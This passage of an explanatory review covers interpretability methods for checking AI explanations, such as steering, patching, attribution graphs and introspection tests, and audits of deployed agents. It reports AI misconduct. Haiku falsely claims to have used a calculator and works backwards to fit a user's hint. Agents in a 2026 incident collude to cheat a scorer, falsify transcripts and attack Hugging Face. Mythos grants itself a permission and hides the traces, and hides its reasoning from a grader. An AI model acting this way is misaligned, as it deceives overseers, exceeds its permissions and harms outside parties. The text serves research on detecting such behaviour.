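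Both directions controlled the next word about equally well. Adding the confidence direction lowered the probability of a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. But the commitment direction hardly affected the confidence ratings, which differed by at most 1.2 points on the ten-digit scale between adding and subtracting it, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. The two directions were almost perpendicular. Under the logit lens, the negative side of the commitment direction favoured words such as "However" and "But". In one model, the confidence direction ran from "flawless" to "questionable".

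This suggests at least two ways to control backtracking, one of which acts mostly on the words that begin it. The confidence direction has wider effects. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding it after the models proposed an answer mid-response, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and made about four fewer proposals. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

They also compared steering with text edits at proposals that the model had been about to question. Steering at a single token lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but raised the share of responses that finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens by only 10 to 26 points. Adding a confident sentence to the text had a smaller effect on the next word, but raised that share by 16 to 44 points. Steering can therefore prevent the word "Wait" without stopping the process that usually follows it.

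These results do not establish that the confidence direction controls a real check for errors. Accuracy changed little when the models backtracked less, but in 84% to 89% of responses the model proposed only one answer. Removing a repeated check from those responses would rarely change the result, whether or not the check was real. When Cheng and colleagues added the confidence direction from the start, one model's accuracy on a 30-problem competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it skipped checks it needed. Delaying the steering by 5,000 tokens raised its accuracy to 79.2%, but another model did worse with the delay than without it.

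For a more direct test, researchers could insert an error into the model's reasoning and measure whether steering changes how often the model finds it. They could also block words such as "Wait" while steering towards backtracking. If the model still went back and corrected the error, the direction would have to do more than make the model write those words.

### Changes that a network never makes itself

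Adding a vector can push activations into states that no input produces, and the network's behavior in those states may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, scaled each steering vector to the length of the average activation. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, strong steering often made the responses impossible to parse.

Shih and colleagues measured how much successful steering can differ from a natural change in activations. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but mixed up the answers so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". Adding a suitable vector to the activations made the model more likely to do the original task. In the two combinations of model and task they tested, the vector was 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations for the correct and the mixed-up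 examples. When they shortened it to that typical length, it had almost no effect.

Copying the natural activation from a correct prompt into a single layer also did very little, producing less than 2% of the effect of copying it into that layer and all later ones. So the steering vector didn't work by recreating the network's normal state at that layer. The researchers had chosen these settings because steering was especially effective there, so the ratios may not be typical.

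Researchers can test this objection by comparing the size of the added vector with differences that occur naturally, then repeating the experiment at that size. The backtracking results of Cheng and colleagues hold up fairly well against it. At a strength of 1, their vector equals the average difference between high and low confidence, and they used strengths between 0.1 and 0.75 for longer passages. However, they measured that difference after the confidence prompt and added the vector at other positions.

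Researchers should also test other vectors of the same length, and random ones may not be enough. In the experiments by Shih and colleagues, the Llama model responded selectively to the direction for its task, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions. Testing only random vectors for comparison could have made Qwen's response look specific to its task direction. It also helps to check the examples used to compute a direction. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is more reliable when the individual differences averaged to produce the direction point the same way.

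Even steering of a natural size doesn't show that a network uses the direction when it isn't being steered. Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly the confidence direction was present without steering. In two of their models, the direction's strength correlated with whether the model committed to its proposed answer (0.49 and 0.64). In the third, that correlation was zero, although steering also worked. In all three, however, the direction's strength correlated with the probability of a backtracking word.

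### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Patching in natural activation values can also mislead. Researchers often replace only an activation's component along one direction or within a small subspace, and Makelov and colleagues show that this can create a variable the network wasn't using.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later parts of the network use only the second. If the activation is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B, the difference between the two activations has no effect on the output.

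Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The component along v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. Replacing B's component with A's adds √2 · v, or (1, 1), which changes B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which it wasn't for either input, and the later layers respond to it. The patch has combined a difference that the later layers don't use with a pathway that was inactive, so it only appears to have found where the network distinguishes A from B.

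Makelov and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2-style sentence tasks about who receives a gift and in fact recall. In one case, a single direction in a layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

The example also suggests two ways to detect the problem. Replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the output doesn't change. If patching one direction changes the output but patching the whole component does not, the direction is suspect. A researcher can also remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read and repeat the patch. Here that leaves only the second number, which is the same for A and B, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that carried the position of a name, and confirmed its role by tracing how other parts of the network used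 it. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this illusion than patches inside a layer.

### Backup pathways

An intervention can also have no effect even though the network uses the variable. Suppose Program A stored the parity in two places, compared the copies before choosing a rule, and tested the number again if they disagreed. Forcing one copy to "odd" would then leave the answer at 3, but forcing both would change it to 19. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues showing that large language models have components that are normally inactive on a task but take over when a researcher disables another component.

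A variable can also travel by several routes at once. In one version of Shih and colleagues' task, blocking a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24%, but blocking four connections together removed 69%. Someone testing only one connection at a time might have concluded that the network barely used the edited state.

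To deal with this, researchers can change all the suspected copies together, as Shih and colleagues did when they patched every remaining layer. They can also hold other parts of the network fixed so they can't compensate. Kang and colleagues did something similar by imposing attention patterns from error-free calculations, and gpt-oss-20b then followed the edited number far more often. Cox and colleagues' negative result in the same model involved a single direction at one layer, so it doesn't rule out an early answer held in several places.

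### Algorithms that fit any network

The most general objection concerns how researchers match a network to an algorithm. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that changing the states and changing the matching variables have corresponding effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

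Program C shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher wants to show that it branches on parity. If it does, setting the parity to "odd" at input 6 should give 19. Row 38 of the table contains 19, which is half of 38, so if the map translates "6, but odd" as "go to row 38", the program prints the predicted number. This works for every even number up to 16. It fails for 18, because the odd rule gives 55 and no row contains 55. Sutter and colleagues rule out such failures by assuming that the network can be made to produce every output. They also assume that different inputs always lead to different activations, so that the map can identify the input and do the remaining computation itself.

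They then trained such maps on real networks. One task was to name who receives a gift. Their algorithm for it had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names were repeated. With a complicated map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control. If the search succeeds there too, the algorithm came from the map. Testing the map on new inputs is of limited help, because Sutter and colleagues already measured accuracy on held-out examples. Inputs of a clearly different kind would be a harder test, since their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned on some inputs will work on others.

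Another control is to limit how complicated the map can be. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, a 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only after training, at roughly the stage when it could do the task. Linear maps could therefore distinguish a network that had learned the task from one that had not, but they may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store variables this way, but no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Since researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

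## Checking a model's explanation against its computation

An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm, and a model's own explanation can serve as the proposal. If a model writes that it added two numbers by carrying a 1, a researcher can look for the carry inside the network, but a researcher who looks only for the carry may miss the method the network actually used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require choosing the variables in advance to trace individual answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, back to the prompt.

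### How an attribution graph works

Single units in a transformer are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the part of each layer working on one token position at a time. It has 30 million units called features, and only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The researchers labelled these features by looking at texts that activated them.

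An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. The researchers build it in five steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They substitute the features for the parts that the transcoder imitates, and hold attention at the recorded patterns.
3. Where the features don't reproduce the original activations exactly, they add the difference as an error term.
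4. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output token.
5. They remove features and links with little influence, and group features with similar meanings.

Steps 2 and 3 produce a replacement model that matches the original on this prompt. Nobody can interpret the error terms, so the larger they are, the more of the computation the graph leaves unexplained.

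Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favour "Austin" directly, so the network seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some of these tests are stricter than others, because the researchers fix activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They give the most weight to Haiku's output, where agreement is not guaranteed.

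### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. Its features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Haiku answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features as before.

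The explanation is partly right, because the network did combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. But the school method carries a 1 from the ones to the tens, and nothing in the graph does that. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it developed its method of adding as it was trained to predict correct sums.

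The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku can predict the correct year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

This supports the view that the last digit is a separate variable, but it doesn't rule out a carry. The school method would also give 1998, because 9 + 9 carries a 1. For 36 + 59, swapping in "6 plus 0" would be a better test. With nothing to carry, the school method would give 86, whereas choosing the number closest to 92 that ends in 6 would give 96.

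### Addition in open models

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes a similar method in Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire found that the model represents a number as positions on several circles, each for the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. For 36 + 59, the circle for 10 would combine 6 and 9 into 5, while the circle for 100 would give a position near 95. Large circles are imprecise, and Goodfire suspects that the small ones help separate neighbouring numbers.

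This resembles Haiku's combination of a rough total and an exact last digit, and neither involves a carry. To find the month six months after August, the same component adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which the model converts to February. If Llama wrote that it had counted through the months one by one, it would be describing a different method.

Goodfire tested this by steering the component's output along all the circles at once, which changed the month Llama predicted. But the steering changes were many times larger than the natural values, which weakens the test, and Goodfire calls its account incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one coherent algorithm. Different models may well use different methods, so finding one in Llama doesn't establish how Haiku adds.

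### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three chains of thought with their graphs. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph led from 64 to its square root, 8, so the written step matched a calculation in the network.

In another example, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers think the model guessed. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making claims without regard for the truth.

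In the last problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, this value depended on the user's 4 and on the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by. Haiku had apparently divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer, although it wrote the steps in the opposite order.

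The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone who checked this step with a calculator could have taken it for a rounded result.

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited groups of features in Haiku by pushing their activations below zero. Inhibiting the features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" or for writing an 8 made a response beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

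They also varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended in whichever answer the user suggested. On the square-root problem, Haiku always calculated the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct result, though with some second-guessing.

Anyone who can submit prompts could run this second test, and its result is strong evidence that the hint determined the answer. A tester could also look for the division without examining the network's internals, by checking whether a suggested answer of 3 leads to a cosine of 0.6. The graph's advantage is that the researchers didn't have to think of division beforehand. The inhibition tests then showed that Haiku used the features involved.

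### A plan that the text doesn't mention

The same method can find choices that a model never describes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote this second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the couplet's line break, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Changing the same features at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

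This meets the first three conditions for a real branch. The alternatives had separate internal representations, these were present before the words were written, and changing them changed the line. Bigelow and colleagues suggested that language models decide what to say as they go, but here the planned ending influenced the words before it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan its rhymes or because the transcoder missed some plans.

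### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism can occur but not how often it does.

A calculation's absence from the graph is also weaker evidence than its presence. In the calculator case, the network may have done something that the transcoder didn't capture. The researchers suggest that it could have favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1. Haiku had no calculator, so its claim about the calculator is false either way.

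Holding attention fixed leaves a larger gap. The graph includes the information that attention brought from the user's 4, but not why the network attended to it. That attention step may be where the network took up the user's answer instead of trying to calculate the cosine, so the graph shows how Haiku worked backwards but not why.

The researchers also chose the reasoning problems with a clear idea of what they might find. They say their tests don't simulate a real audit, in which nobody knows what is wrong. In their view, failing to find a problem this way would be little evidence that a model is safe.

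Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a computation that Hanna and colleagues had already partly explained. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and they had found units that suppress years before the given one and favour years after it.

Goodfire's transcoder also had features related to larger numbers, but their effects differed from those of the units. The most influential feature promoted large numbers mostly regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Together, the features might still produce the right comparison. But a transcoder can evidently divide a computation differently from the network's own units, so a single feature shouldn't count as a step in the network's computation.

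### Asking a model about a planted concept

Explanations would be easier to check if models could report their own internal states. To test whether they can, researchers need a state whose content they know. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states by steering the model with a vector for a known concept. To get the vector for "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

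In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and did so before mentioning the concept in any other way. Without the last condition, a model could pass by inferring the concept from its own text. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

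At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of planted concepts. None of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without a planted one, so by the 3/n rule, a false-alarm rate above 3% is unlikely.

The vectors did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", which suggests that they did not simply make "yes" more likely. The explanation in the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", planting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

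In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had intended to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of "bread" to the activations before that point, the model tended to say it had intended the word.

So the answer depended on earlier activations as well as the text. This is good evidence that a report of intention can have an internal basis. But the researcher had supplied both the word and the activation, so the model claimed a choice it never made.

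### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the planted-concept experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. They counted only responses coherent enough to judge. Qwen3-235B claimed a detection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed a detection in the 30 and 50 trials without a planted concept.

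When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong answers should have been related to the correct ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. The researchers compare this with an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson.

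Their controls also showed how much the results depend on the wording. At one of the best settings, Qwen claimed that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and it answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a planted thought more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, though, the models were as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in themselves, so a "yes" at those layers is not evidence of introspection.

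*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that models can also identify which concept was planted. The researchers planted a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the transcript was the same whether or not they had planted anything. When the model had to pick one of nine concepts, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right one. Perfect identification would require 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely. Detecting an anomaly can't explain this result by itself, but it could in combination with a lingering trace of the concept.

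A model's training affects how reliably it reports a planted concept. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a concept in 42.3% of trials where none had been planted, and about as often when one had. The version trained as an assistant made no false reports. In another open model, OLMo, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

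The assistant version of Gemma detected 10.8% of the concepts planted at one strength. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised this to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model's usual denial that it detected a concept was therefore poor evidence that the information was missing.

The researchers also traced a possible mechanism. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". So the planted concepts don't all work through one direction that favours "yes". But a mechanism that responds to so many kinds of disturbance also fits the view that the model detects an anomaly without identifying its content.

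### Planted thoughts and unusual prompts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models detect interference with their activations at all. In Lindsey's main test, every trial with a planted concept was also unusual, so the model could succeed by reporting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations.

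Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished trials with planted concepts from normal trials better than chance, but they also classified the unusual prompts as planted thoughts. This is understandable, since the only other option was that nothing had happened. The better test offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama then did little better than chance and chose "planted thought" too often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

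They object that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't conclude that language models can't introspect. A simple rule that reported tampering whenever an activation was unusually large could also pass a detection test, without representing anything about the network's state. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used.

In experiments where models learn to predict labels based on their own activations, classifiers that received only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. The models' success is therefore no evidence that they read their own activations.

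Even a perfect score at naming planted concepts would show only that a model can report something present in its activations. To explain why it chose one method over another, the model would also have to report which of its internal states caused the choice.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can also use a language model to describe the activations of the model they are studying, instead of relying on that model's own report. They can copy an activation into a separate run whose prompt asks for a description, or train a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools did not help predict the effects of edits.

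Known answers are hard to get for a model's unwritten reasoning. Reconstruction offers a way to score a description without them. One model turns the activation h into a sentence, and another, which sees only the sentence, tries to recover the activation. If its reconstruction is ĥ and the average activation is h̄, a common score is

score = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. A sentence that leads to a high score must carry information about the activation, but it can still contain false claims.

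Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 0.3), and the average activation is (0, 0). The 3 means that the text is about geometry, and the 0.3 means that the model favours a diagram over algebra. The description reads "a geometry problem; the model favours algebra", and the second model turns this into (3, −0.3). The squared error is 0.36, compared with 9.09 for guessing the average, so the score is 96% even though the description gives the wrong preference. If the second model ignored the claim about algebra and returned (3, 0), the score would be 99%.

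The describing model has also learned from texts in which people explain their choices. Once it can tell from an activation that the text is about a geometry problem, it can write a plausible thought about such a problem. If the two models train together, they may also develop a private code in which phrases lose their ordinary meanings.

A researcher can test a single claim by reversing it in the description and measuring whether the reconstruction gets worse. Comparing the description with one that another model writes from the transcript alone would show how much of it came from the activation. Neither test shows that the network used the information; showing that would again require an intervention.

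### Concepts that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that a model can report. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, links directions in the residual stream to single words. For layer l, they calculate

J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l)

The derivative measures how a small change at position t and layer l would affect the last layer at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts, then convert the result into token scores in the usual way. The logit lens doesn't correct for the layers in between. Averaging over many texts picks out directions that tend to make the model write a particular word, whatever the context.

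In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the model answered, and the model named soccer. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. But swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. The model's reports thus depended mainly on a small part of its representation.

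The researchers defined the J-lens by its effects on output, so some link with reports was to be expected, and the comparison with the remainder is more informative. The experiment doesn't show when the model chose the sport, because the researchers read the activations just before the answer and made the swap at every position. To establish that the model had picked soccer when it was told to think of a sport, they would have to find the choice at that earlier point and change it there.

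The researchers also repeated the planted-thought test, but wrote the claim of detection into the model's response. Without a planted concept, the most likely answer was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-lens while the model processed the question. When they planted "lightning" there instead, the model reported lightning, and in most trials overall its report included the planted concept. This suggests that a default answer like "elephant" can have an internal source. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the test shows only that the model can name a concept, not that it can detect one.

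The J-lens has other limits. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it wrote an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the top J-lens readings. When they instead asked beforehand which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readings while the model was still processing the passage.

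The network used the property in both cases, but represented it in a reportable form only when the question required it. Haiku's two paths for adding 36 and 59 may be a similar case, though nobody has tested them with the J-lens. If so, Haiku would have to produce a new description when asked afterwards how it added the numbers, and the school method is the most common description in its training data.

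## Audits and investigations of deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and could run the model as often as they liked. Investigators of a real incident start with whatever records exist and may not be able to run the model. Most of their conclusions about motives therefore come from transcripts.

### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

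The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it, and cared less about stealing answers. An AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled their motives. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they point out that an agent might want other agents' records in order to learn about the scorer.

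The agents' situation supports the conclusion too. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, but rarely stopped because of it. One agent refused to take part, but another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

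The evidence that agents wanted to help each other is harder to interpret, because the same messages could have other explanations. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is stronger evidence than a statement of goodwill. But some of them believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

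### Problems with the records

The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, so the recorded command or output didn't match what the computer had done. They were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

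The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. This makes it less likely that they wrote their reasoning to mislead a reader, but it doesn't rule out post-hoc descriptions, which a model can write without intending to deceive.

There were too many transcripts for the investigators to read themselves, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent gave a malicious change an innocent-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

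### What internal measurements could have added

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't run even text-based experiments on it. With access, they could have returned to the point where an agent joined the attack, removed its sentences about helping the others, and counted how often it still joined across repeated runs. Those sentences may have had as little effect as the statements about survival in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario.

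Someone with the weights could also recompute the agents' activations from the transcripts. The falsified entries wouldn't prevent this, because the agents read the same false output that the transcripts contain. But parts of many transcripts are missing.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what it would take to show that an agent knew its action was unauthorised and continued anyway. Its author had trained a transformer with 599,296 parameters to add three-digit numbers. Probes could read the carries almost perfectly, but some of the mechanisms that looked convincing at first failed when the author tested them on new examples. For the agents, the post suggests looking for an internal representation of what they were authorised to do, and then asking three questions:

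1. Does the strength of this representation before an action predict whether the agent stops?
2. Does the result hold for other wordings, tasks and models?
3. Does changing the representation make the agent more or less likely to go ahead?

The incident's transcripts would be of little use for the first question because so few agents refused to continue. If one agent in a thousand refuses, a predictor that always outputs "continues" is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers would have to create similar situations in which more agents refuse, which requires a working copy of the model.

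The answers could affect how developers respond. If the agents' internal representation of a task's limits was strong and they continued anyway, teaching them to recognise those limits would probably not help much. If the representation was weak, or had no effect on their actions, their written remarks about the limits may have been little more than stock phrases.

### Internal evidence from developers

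Developers can make such measurements on their own models, and some publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging assessment of the model's alignment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes one case, in which the model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had. It then removed the traces and commented that this was innocent tidying.

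The researchers tested that explanation with two tools. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into sentences, described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

Both readings contradict the model's comment, but neither shows that a goal of concealment caused the cleanup. Someone who read that the model had given itself a forbidden permission and then deleted the evidence would suspect concealment without seeing any activations. The features may reflect the association between those actions and concealment, and the verbalizer's output may reflect the same inference. The readings therefore don't establish Transformer's conclusion that the model knew it was breaking the rules, did so anyway and then lied. A stronger test would suppress the concealment features and check whether the model stopped removing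 evidence of its violations but still cleaned up harmless files.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes another case, in which the model reasoned internally during training about how to hide its actions from a grader, but the scratchpad where it writes its reasoning contained none of this. The internal reading revealed reasoning that a monitor could not have found in the scratchpad, although the model's actions might still have revealed it. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

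In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had attacked outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* lists resampling and an analysis of activations among the assessment's methods.

The figures for one of these incidents come from text the model wrote. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered that its target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise. The other 21% of the time, it said the target was a real machine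 that was still part of the exercise.

These later answers are new self-reports, so they are weak evidence of what the model represented during the attack. The 1% figure comes from the attack itself but would miss any suspicion the model never wrote down. A probe trained to distinguish test machines from outsiders' machines might detect such a suspicion.

Text will become weaker evidence about a model if chains of thought get harder to interpret. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

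### Safety claims that tests can't verify

Regulators increasingly ask developers for evidence about hidden properties. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. For each, they compared the access its safety claims presuppose with the access independent evaluators normally get, and called the difference the audit gap. The comparison involves some judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

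They mainly argue, as Santos-Grueiro did formally, that a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model without that objective. They apply this argument to claims that something dangerous, such as a hidden objective or deception, is absent. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims that a capability is present or that bias stays within a certain limit.

They propose a voluntary trial in which developers support a specific claim with internal evidence. Suppose the claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the developer would supply three things:

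1. A linear probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt will trigger this refusal.
2. A patching experiment that identifies components the model needs in order to refuse.
3. A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

An independent evaluator would repeat each test in a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the weights sealed. Someone other than the developer would set minimum thresholds in advance, including an AUC of 95% for the probe. The evaluator would publish the result even if the tests failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are already feasible in such enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching is not yet feasible there for models with more than about 400 billion.

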